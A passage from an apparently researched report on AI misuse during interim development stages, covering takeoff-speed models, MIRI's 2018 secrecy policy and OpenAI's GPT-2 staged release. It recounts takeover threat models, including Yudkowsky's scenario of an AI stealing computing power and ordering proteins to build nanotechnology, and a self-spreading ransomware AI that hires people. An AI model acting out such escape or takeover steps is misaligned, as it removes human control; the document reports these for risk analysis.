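Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer than Yampolskiy to describing misuse at the interim stage. They sorted catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose decisions cause the disaster. Their scale of power runs from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, through "young AI" to "mature AI", which has taken over the world. A young AI is already improving itself, probably with human help at first, and is more able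 than most people but not superintelligent. Their table lists a doomsday weapon for global blackmail as the risk from a young AI that serves malevolent people.

Some of their scenarios need even less. In 2017 there were two large outbreaks of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a version that would keep the money and use it to pay people to install it on more computers and add new abilities. Such a program would be a criminal tool from the start, and it would improve itself indirectly, through the programmers it hired.

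They also considered an AI that could take over the world without much self-improvement, and called it "the ultimate weapon" for its owner, whatever the owner's goals. One route they described starts with the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has armed forces, a great deal of information and plenty of money. A fairly limited AI might help it use these decisively. Better laboratory security would not help here, because the threat comes from insiders.

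Like Pistono and Yampolskiy, they left some things out, deliberately keeping their overview of what a malicious program might target incomplete to avoid giving terrorists ideas. The scheme has lasted reasonably well, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it and Yampolskiy's among earlier attempts to organize the subject. The concern with weaker systems has lasted too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn about superintelligence, but also that the spread of AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

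### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

How much this matters depends on how long the unfinished versions exist. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described three ways self-improvement might go. He illustrated them with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942, though he said he was not arguing by analogy.

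In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of an explosion depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

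For an AI, *k* is the return on using intelligence to get more intelligence. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is less than 1. Yudkowsky's argument for this case is that many problems require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. An AI that invests work *w* in itself then gets back only about log(*w*). If *w* is a million, log(*w*) is 6 in base 10. Reinvesting those 6 units gives log(1,000,006), or about 6.000003, so the second round adds almost nothing. In his scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. A million copies achieve little more than one and cost more than they are worth, and life continues much as before for centuries.

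In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The same seems to have been true of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Yudkowsky attributes approximately this view to the economist Robin Hanson. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. As AIs become cheaper, they do more of the world's work, until the economy doubles in between a month and a year. The disruption is enormous, but people have some chance to react.

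In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short. Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from early hominids to modern humans. People have also never been able to use science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. In his scenario, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals far more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. It soon learns to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories (some deliver within 72 hours), and uses them to develop nanotechnology.

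Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic outlined a similar range of futures in June 2026, according to the news report *Anthropic suggests slowing AI research until we can align it* (2026). AI capabilities may flatten out, they may keep growing but run into bottlenecks elsewhere, or AI may become capable of full recursive self-improvement.

### How takeoff speed affects misuse

If a self-improving system goes from its first useful version to full capability in days, there is little time to misuse it along the way. A thief would have to copy the system, get it running and find a use for it, while the original became far more capable than the copy. In that case, almost all the danger comes from the finished system and from whoever controls it, if anyone does.

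But the interim stage could be long even if the explosion is sudden. Fermi's team piled up more than 50 layers of uranium and graphite before the reactor could sustain a reaction. Similarly, if Sandberg's threshold is high, an AI might spend years as an excellent programmer before Yudkowsky's explosion begins.

If development takes years, there will be many usable versions. A company that produces a new one every three months for eight years will have made 32, and a thief may want one that the company stopped using long ago. Slow progress also gives defenders time, as Hibbard argued. The danger to a victim depends on how far the attacker's system is ahead of the victim's own. In Yudkowsky's combustion scenario, many people have AIs of similar ability, so this gap may be small. If one secretive project improves slowly while everyone else stands still, the gap could be very large.

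If progress stalls, the interim stage is permanent, and how bad this is depends on where progress stalls. In Yudkowsky's fizzle, AI is not worth building for most skilled work, so it may not be worth stealing either. A system that stalled after becoming cheap and very good at finding security holes would be a lasting problem, though defenders would at least know what threat they faced and could use similar systems to repair their own software.

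According to Turchin, one reason to expect slow progress is that a self-improving system has to check whether each change is an improvement. He reports that confirming a new chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games against the old one, or about a day on a home computer. He may be underestimating the number of games needed. In his example, one program wins 5,050 games and the other 4,950, but two equally good programs would produce a result at least that uneven about a third of the time, ignoring draws. Chess programs are also easier to compare than more general AIs, because chess has clear winners. For a more general AI, Turchin expects the amount of testing to grow exponentially with its complexity, unless its makers are willing to let errors accumulate.

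Turchin and Denkenberger also considered how far apart rival projects would finish. They guessed that about a hundred teams were trying to build a general AI, and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another, evenly spaced. One team would then finish about every seven days. Since testing might take longer than that, they expected several takeoffs at once. The number of teams is only a guess at the order of magnitude, and nobody knows whether the finishing times would be evenly spaced. But if rivals are that close, theft could matter even in a fast takeoff, because a team that saved two weeks by stealing a version could overtake the leaders.

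### If recursive self-improvement is impossible

All three growth paths assume that an AI can use its intelligence to improve itself, even if the gains are small. Many people doubt that it could keep doing so, and some of Yampolskiy's objections, if correct, would make this impossible. How much each objection matters for misuse depends on how low a limit it sets on self-improvement.

Computation has physical limits, because signals cannot travel faster than light and computers need energy and matter. Yampolskiy thought that we are probably very far from these limits, and that a process which eventually reached them would still seem to us to produce superintelligence. The newsletter The Attack Surface, reporting on interviews with 25 researchers, predicts that physical limits will prevent unlimited growth, but notes that many researchers expect AI to go far beyond human level if it becomes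 good enough at AI development.

Other objections come from mathematical logic. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a property such as being very intelligent. This is a serious problem for an AI that improves itself by searching through arbitrary programs, but engineers can still test a particular program they have designed. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently expressive mathematical system cannot prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent. An AI that required such a proof before changing itself might never change. However, ordinary programmers release software without such a proof, and a thief would be even less likely to require one.

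Yampolskiy summarizes Matthew Mahoney's argument that a program gains very little information by improving itself. Suppose a program writes an improved program, which writes another, and so on, with no outside help. Anyone who has the first program can obtain the *n*th by running the process and counting to *n*, so the *n*th program contains hardly more information than the first program and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂(*n*) bits, so after a million generations the sequence has gained about 20 bits, fewer than ordinary computer text uses to store three letters.

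The argument appears sound, but it applies only to a program that learns nothing from the world, which excludes a self-improving system with an internet connection. It also has little bearing on how useful a program could be. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and reached superhuman play mostly by computation. A program could find security holes in software in much the same way, since the holes are already implicit in the code.

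Chalmers raised the possibility that the ability to design better software does not correlate with the other abilities people care about. A system might then become a superb programmer but remain very bad at philosophy. Such a system would fall short of superintelligence, but it could still be used to attack computer networks.

Yampolskiy also speculated that a program needs roughly human intelligence before recursive self-improvement can start, though he did not rule out less. Others have argued that it needs more than human ability, which would make the process very hard to start, since people would first have to build a superhuman machine without the help of self-improvement. If they are right, Sandberg's threshold is very high, and the machine would be worth stealing well before reaching it.

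The legal scholar Peter Salib raises a different objection. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself might decline to, because it would have reasons to fear its improved successor similar to those people have to fear systems more capable than themselves. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume and that regulators should redouble their attention to other risks. An AI that refused to improve would stay at the level it had reached, and its owner or a thief could go on using it.

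## MIRI stops publishing by default, 2018 to 2024

The researchers who catalogued ways to misuse AI between 2015 and 2018 published most of their thinking and left out a few details. In November 2018 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, decided instead to keep most of its results private and publish only occasional exceptions.

By then MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was no longer trying to build a seed AI. Its researchers worked on alignment, mostly through mathematics. They wanted to clarify the basic concepts so that whoever built an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do) would understand how to aim it at a chosen task. MIRI announced its new policy in a post called *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which several staff members co-wrote and Nate Soares, the executive director, signed.

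### The policy

MIRI called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. In most academic research, by contrast, people publish a result unless they have a reason not to.

MIRI was already checking some results for danger before the new policy. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in the post that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. By Salamon's account, it involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Under the new policy, results that nobody had checked would go unpublished by default.

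Much of the secrecy concerned a research program that MIRI had started in 2017. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in a model to reduce its errors. This can produce a system that works well without its makers understanding how. MIRI was looking for a different foundation for AI, as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and align. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares gave no technical details, but he acknowledged that the new algorithms would not be recognizing cats in pictures anytime soon.

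### Five reasons

The first reason Soares gave was urgency. MIRI thought AGI was a likely cause of human extinction or some comparable catastrophe, and it did not know how much time was left. Urgency could equally be a reason to publish everything and hope that others help, but his other reasons explain why he expected secrecy to be faster.

One of Soares's reasons was that half-formed ideas would not help outsiders much. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on his experiments in electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same intuitions in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes. He kept meeting people who had read some of MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, so he doubted that outsiders were losing much.

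Soares also thought MIRI would reach the important insights sooner if its researchers did not have to explain themselves or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He pointed out that people working alone or far from their colleagues did much early scientific work, and that many company founders find it useful to work in secret at first.

Then there was the danger. Soares considered it reasonable to worry that an insight about alignment might also help people build more capable AI.

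The remaining reason for the new policy was that it let researchers discuss an idea at the office and postpone the question of whether it was dangerous until somebody wanted to release it. Under the old arrangement, they felt they should consider the danger before sharing an idea even with colleagues. Many of them, including Soares, noticed that they were flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through. He called this having "walls within their own heads". MIRI had tried the new approach at closed retreats and in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

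These reports are the only evidence Soares offered that secrecy helps people think, and they are rather weak. A retreat also gets people away from meetings and email, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from secrecy. The people who judged the results had also chosen to try it.

Only one of the five reasons depends on MIRI's research being dangerous. The wish to work quickly, the low value of rough notes and the effort of writing things up would all apply to harmless work. The mental walls depend on researchers being afraid, even if their fears are unfounded, and Soares wrote that the policy had helped in cases where the fears later looked "paranoid or silly". MIRI would therefore have had a fair case for the policy even without any dangerous knowledge to hide, though people often cite it as an organization that hid such knowledge.

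### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain how alignment research might or might not help people build more powerful AI.

Interval arithmetic is a way of keeping track of errors. An ordinary program that takes the square root of 4 returns 2. A program using interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound on the number and returns a lower and an upper bound on its square root. If the number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between √3.9 ≈ 1.975 and √4.1 ≈ 2.025, which the program might round outward to 1.97 and 2.03 so that the true answer cannot fall outside. This takes more work than the ordinary method, and its only purpose is to guarantee that the error is no larger than the user thinks. Discovering interval arithmetic carried no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that take up most of a modern AI system's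 computing time.

Probability theory does not itself sort cat pictures, and a programmer can build a system that does without thinking much about probability. But the people who discovered machine learning relied heavily on probability and statistics, and researchers still use both to reason about their algorithms. Anyone trying to prevent modern AI by suppressing the mathematics that led to it would have had to start centuries ago, with no way of knowing which parts would matter.

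Soares wanted to spread MIRI's results as widely as possible if they turned out to resemble interval arithmetic, so that the people building AI would adopt them. He was much less sure that publishing would do any good if the results were more like probability theory. He did not think anyone could tell in advance which it would be, since it might take five or ten years to see where an insight leads, so he favoured caution and a delay, possibly a very long one.

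Unpredictability alone does not justify this conclusion, because an insight can also help alignment in ways that nobody foresaw. Probability theory, for example, is as useful for measuring how often a system fails as for making it more capable. The argument also needs a reason to expect the surprises to be bad on balance. One possible reason is that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so an idea is more likely to reach someone who will use it to build a stronger system. Another is that MIRI can release a result later but cannot take back one it has already released. Soares relied partly on this second reason. Waiting would let MIRI decide later whether to share a finding with the public or only with other careful research groups. He acknowledged that a late release leaves others less time to build on the work, and that somebody else may waste effort finding the same thing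 in the meantime.

The argument also depends on how soon AGI arrives. If deep learning (training large neural networks, usually by gradient descent) was already close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's new foundations could hardly have influenced capabilities in time, and keeping them secret would have protected very little. MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

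### Spillover and misuse

Soares feared that MIRI's ideas would make other people's systems more capable before anyone knew how to align them. A MIRI employee gave the same account in late 2025, writing in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that MIRI had closed its research for fear of accelerating progress toward superintelligence. None of the five reasons for not publishing was that somebody might misuse a partly developed MIRI system. It is hard to see what they could have stolen, since the software was not meant to do anything impressive.

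Some later accounts mix misuse with other risks. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI adopted the policy "to prevent potential misuse or risks" from spreading sensitive safety work. The part about risks is right, but MIRI's post does not support the part about misuse.

The two worries are still related, because both involve a stranger using published research to build a more capable system. Suppose MIRI, while trying to make a learning algorithm easier to understand, had found a way to make it ten times as efficient and published the result. A company could have used the paper to train a much better model. The company might then have lost control of the model, as Soares feared, or an employee might have misused it. Keeping the paper private would have delayed both outcomes.

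The two worries lead to different decisions about what to withhold, though. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what a reader could do with a result this year. By that test, MIRI could have published nearly all its theory, since work such as logical induction is of no use to a criminal. It would have had to withhold a program that finds security holes, even one containing no new ideas. Someone worried about spillover would have much less reason to withhold that program and much more reason to withhold the theory. A list of security holes also becomes less dangerous as people repair them, whereas a deep idea may become more useful over the years as others find ways to apply it.

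### Costs and reactions

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. Visitors and scholars elsewhere would give less useful feedback on work they could not see. Donors would find it harder to tell whether MIRI deserved their money. Secrecy would also create social difficulties and administrative work. MIRI would do less to speed up other people's alignment research, although Soares wasn't very worried about that. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and expected to accept most of the remaining drawbacks in full.

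He added that these same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. Since then, money had become less scarce, and MIRI no longer thought persuading the wider field was what it did best.

Axios described MIRI's decision as the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about open publication. Jack Clark, then policy director at the AI research company OpenAI, mildly approved. He thought it useful for one organization to take this step, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had said in its own charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

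LessWrong readers discussed the policy under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post linking to the announcement. Ben Pace thought the policy was a very bad strategy for attracting people to the field but a sensible one for an organization that cared only about making progress. David Manheim recognized the mental walls from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack because it might give someone ideas. His comment was the closest the discussion came to addressing deliberate misuse.

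A student using the name TurnTrout, who was writing a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI does, expected to find it frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew, but still thought the policy might be beneficial. Another commenter, John Maxwell, saw some value in independent work, because separate teams are unlikely to overlook the same flaw. He cited a practice at NASA, where three teams write the same software separately and the spacecraft goes by majority vote. The spacecraft can compare all three answers, but if MIRI never releases its solution to a problem, only MIRI can compare it with an outside researcher's.

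Donald Hobson thought MIRI had forgotten about newcomers. Someone who might join in five years would be reading its work now, to see whether they were suited to it and to start thinking along the right lines. He suggested posting rough scraps once MIRI was confident they were safe. His suggestion answers the complaint that writing papers takes too long, but not Soares's claim that nobody can be confident of safety so early.

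Maxwell also pointed out that the post used "optimization" in two senses. One was the mathematical sense of finding the highest or lowest value of a function, and the other was an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought this might be confusing MIRI's own researchers. He could make this criticism only because MIRI had published the passage, and MIRI would lose such feedback on work it kept private.

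### Closure and operational security

MIRI's announcement contains little about theft. Yudkowsky had covered the subject a year earlier, in a November 2017 reply to an AI researcher who asked him what a good AGI project would be like. MIRI published a lightly edited copy of the reply in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022).

Yudkowsky thought a good project needs trustworthy people in command, a real commitment to the common good, enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals, and somebody who understands alignment deeply and has the power to insist on it. It also needs "research closure", the ability to keep its ideas and code private by default, and operational security ("opsec"), which stops outsiders from taking them. He described several levels of each requirement.

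| Level | Research closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | People may keep a discovery to themselves, at some personal cost | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group works inside the project with its leaders' approval | Files are encrypted, and a staff member's little brother could not steal them |
| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
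| Excellent | Not described | Military or national-security standard |

For adequate security, Yudkowsky wanted background checks like those for a government security clearance, guards in the server room, and computers with no connection to the outside world. He doubted that anyone could seek military-standard security without making matters worse, because he trusted no organization able to provide it.

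These demands come from how he imagined a project close to success. He expected its builders to spend at least a year with an AGI they could not yet safely use, even for the limited task of stopping others from building a dangerous one. During that year, anyone with a copy of the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. If several governments stole it, he thought at least one would probably get alignment wrong, and each would be afraid of the others. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad. He guessed that a copier who knew the main ideas and lessons could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. If the original took 500 people five years, for example, 50 people could make the copy in the same time.

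Yudkowsky's year-long delay is an interim stage, and probably the most dangerous one anyone has described. The thieves he describes mostly do not intend the harm they cause. They steal the system to gain an advantage or because they fear a rival, and then lose control of it. By the definition used here, this is an accident that follows a theft. The same precautions would also stop a thief who did intend harm, and would do so at much earlier stages, when the system could break into computers but could not threaten the world.

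Yudkowsky also trusted owners less than many advocates of secrecy did. In his view, the technical leaders of an adequate project could prepare a way to erase the disks in case the board decided to release the AI to everyone, and the board would not object to this precaution. At a minimum, board members should not be talking about how great dictatorship would be if they were the dictators. Hibbard had worried in 2008 that secrecy would let a few people abuse an AI unseen. Yudkowsky's answer was to choose better people, but outsiders cannot check whether a project has done so.

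Yudkowsky's version of closure also conflicts somewhat with the policy MIRI adopted a year later. Soares expected much of the policy's benefit to come from researchers talking freely among themselves, while Yudkowsky wanted to keep information from any staff member who did not need it. Researchers who talk freely learn more that they could reveal or take to another employer. This probably mattered little for MIRI's abstract research in 2018, but would matter a lot for a project with a working system.

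He mentioned the common objection that somebody else will probably publish a similar idea six months later anyway, and complained that people who say this treat anyone who disagrees as arrogant. By his own figures, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because a project that needs a one-year lead would get half of it from a six-month delay. The delay would help an organization with no system of its own much less.

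### What the closed research produced

In its review of 2018, MIRI described its progress on the new research as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. It added three researchers and expected to hire six to eight in all by the end of 2019, short of its target of ten. Its income fell by 12% to about $5.1 million, and it had 27% fewer new donors than in 2017. MIRI attributed much of this to an unusual surge in cryptocurrency donations the year before. The new publishing policy can't explain much of the fall, because MIRI did not announce it until late November.

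The same review gives a small example of how publishing less made MIRI's progress harder for outsiders to judge. A year earlier Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's more theoretical research, had predicted how much progress it would make in five areas. The published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But MIRI had kept more of its work private than he expected, so the shortfall did not show that its researchers had achieved less. MIRI then stopped making these predictions because it could not foresee what it would choose to disclose.

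Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was simply very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem, he thought, was that the work was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI. Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used milder language, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected".

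Most of MIRI's other research was private too. It did publish some, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (a new mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings) and Vanessa Kosoy's work with Alex Appel on reasoning when every hypothesis one has considered may be wrong. But it warned readers that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

MIRI eventually turned to politics instead of looking mainly for another technical program. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarized a new strategy that put public communication and policy first. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Such a strategy requires publicity, and MIRI (2025) describes its work since about 2022, when technical research stopped being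 its main focus, as raising an alarm. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's researchers published a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

In 2026 MIRI publishes a great deal, but little of it is the kind of research the 2018 policy was meant to cover. MIRI's listed updates include a policy memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI and a news channel called AI StopWatch. MIRI still supports a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. An announcement that the 2018 policy has ended is hard to find, but the policy now applies to much less work.

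### What outsiders can check

Clark hoped the policy would generate data, and it has generated some about the drawbacks. MIRI kept growing under the policy, and its staff was at its largest in 2020. It did not run out of money either, although two grantmakers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided more than four-fifths of its income that year.

One would expect this pattern if secrecy puts off small donors more than large ones, who can ask for a private explanation. A reader commenting on the 2025 fundraiser made a similar complaint, writing that withholding work might be reasonable when asking rich donors for money but was a poor way to ask the public. The reader wanted at least a rough idea of how many hours MIRI had put into the projects it considered too dangerous to describe. The MIRI employee answered that MIRI had left out lists and budgets because it preferred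 to stay flexible and avoid having to justify each experiment exhaustively, not because it feared speeding up AI. MIRI fell short of its $6 million target in that fundraiser, its first in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, one donor then gave $2.9 million to complete it and Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million. By then MIRI was raising money mainly for its public work, so the result is not a clean test of how secrecy affects donations either.

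It is harder to tell whether secrecy helped the research. The employee considered MIRI's older theoretical work, much of it public, a "slam dunk", and thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee may have meant a different project from the one Soares gave up on in 2020, since the dates don't quite match. Two or three projects are too few to show whether secrecy made a difference, and the failed work was probably more ambitious than the earlier work. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, for a total of between $35 million and $44 million. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this went to closed research.

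Outsiders can tell even less about whether the policy made anyone safer, because they would have to see the withheld ideas and judge what other people would have done with them. MIRI concluded that the research had failed as a way to align AI, but it might still have contained something useful to people building more capable systems. Deep learning has advanced a long way since 2018 without any obvious need for new foundations, which Soares could not have counted on at the time. That makes it less likely that MIRI withheld anything important to capabilities.

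MIRI could let a few trusted outsiders read the old work and describe its contents in general terms. An account of the dead ends might also save other researchers from repeating them. But Soares's argument for closing the research includes no criterion for when it would be safe to open. If nobody can predict where an insight will lead, MIRI can't be sure that a failed project from 2020 is harmless, and could keep it private indefinitely for the same reason.

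## Does withholding research prevent misuse? The debate of 2015 to 2023

In December 2015, OpenAI promised to publish its research. Its retreat from that promise produced much of the public argument about whether withholding AI research prevents misuse. MIRI had never promised to publish everything, so few outsiders could complain when it stopped.

### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's founders feared that one company, such as Google, would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Sam Altman, one of the two chairmen, told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Elon Musk, the other chairman, said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so if everyone had AI, the good majority would contain the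 bad actors. He said that if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI far more powerful than the rest, nothing could counteract it.

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted this exchange and argued that the founders were worried about the wrong person. Dr. Evil matters only if somebody can control a superhuman AI, and Alexander thought even that was more than we have a right to expect. He was more afraid of a Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but does not bother with safety. A careful Dr. Good must spend years testing, so she loses any fair race. Her best hope is that the cleverest researchers join her team and give it a lead. If she puts her discoveries on the internet before she knows how to use them safely, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, and the most careless person in the world then sets the pace for everybody.

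Alexander assumed a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far above human level in about a month. Making sure that everyone had an AI would then achieve little. He granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but even then he doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible. People had once feared the same of Microsoft, and governments can break up a company that grows too powerful.

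He had less to say about misuse during a slow takeoff, when Dr. Evil would get a free copy of each version long before any version was superhuman. Altman's answer applies to this case, but it assumes that many well-meaning owners can undo what one criminal does. They sometimes can, as when a criminal uses the system to look for a security flaw in a bank's software and the bank uses its own copy to find the flaw first. But if the criminal uses it to write a convincing letter to a lonely pensioner, the bank's copy does little to protect the pensioner.

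Alexander hoped that OpenAI's leaders at least had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told the other founders in an email that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The software developer Simon Willison later quoted the email on his blog.

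Sutskever's stated reason for sharing everything in the meantime was recruitment. He expected openness to become a danger, whereas Altman had presented it as a protection against bad actors. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote the same month that only OpenAI's mission was fixed and that everything else, including openness, was a tactic.

OpenAI published a milder version of this forecast in its April 2018 charter. It said that it published most of its AI research, but expected to publish less for safety and security reasons and to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. It did not say how it would decide which results to withhold.

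### The Malicious Use report

Two months before the charter, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had suggested some ways to decide what to publish. Its 26 authors, including Yampolskiy and OpenAI's Jack Clark, wrote up the conclusions of an Oxford workshop and of their research after it. They considered only deliberate harm from AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so they mostly left superintelligence aside.

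Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove a trade-off that limits many criminals. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message to fool that person. This works better than bulk spam but takes far more labour. A program that does the research and the writing could let a fraudster send personal messages in bulk. They also expected AI to play a central role in many security problems "well before" it could outperform people at everything. This resembles the worry about interim stages, though they did not discuss self-improvement.

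"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse. Researchers should take possible misuse into account when choosing what to work on, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

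"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was more tentative about openness, offering ideas to explore rather than rules. Researchers in especially sensitive areas might assess a paper's risks before publishing it. Groups might share some results only under arrangements that favour safety and security. A developer might use "central access licensing", keeping the system on its own computers and letting customers use it under agreed terms, so that nobody else has a copy.

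OpenAI later offered GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, in roughly this way. Unlike withholding a paper, central access lets a developer watch what customers do and cut off those who abuse the system. Neither measure stops insiders or thieves.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first visibly acted on its forecast on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. GPT-2 could not improve itself, but it is relevant because OpenAI withheld it explicitly to prevent misuse and then reported on what happened.

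OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore released a much smaller model and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, its training code and the dataset. It called this decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer groups could do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the consequences.

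OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although many people remember OpenAI calling the model that, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeats the claim. The announcement also does not contain the term "staged release", which OpenAI adopted in May when it published the next larger version of the model.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What OpenAI released or shared with it |
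|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes; larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Code, weights and a program to detect GPT-2's output |

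OpenAI originally listed the three smaller GPT-2 models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The date of the last release comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report on the experiment, the company spaced out the releases so it had time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In the meantime, four outside groups studied the models, at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

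### What OpenAI found

By August, OpenAI had reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist presumably would. A later Cornell survey scored credibility out of 10 and gave the 355-million version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. So by keeping the full model back after August, OpenAI was withholding an improvement of about 0.2 points. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the model.

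The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned versions of the model on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was feasible, but not that anyone was doing it.

Detecting the output proved difficult. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August, it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so more than four-fifths of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly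 flag 990.

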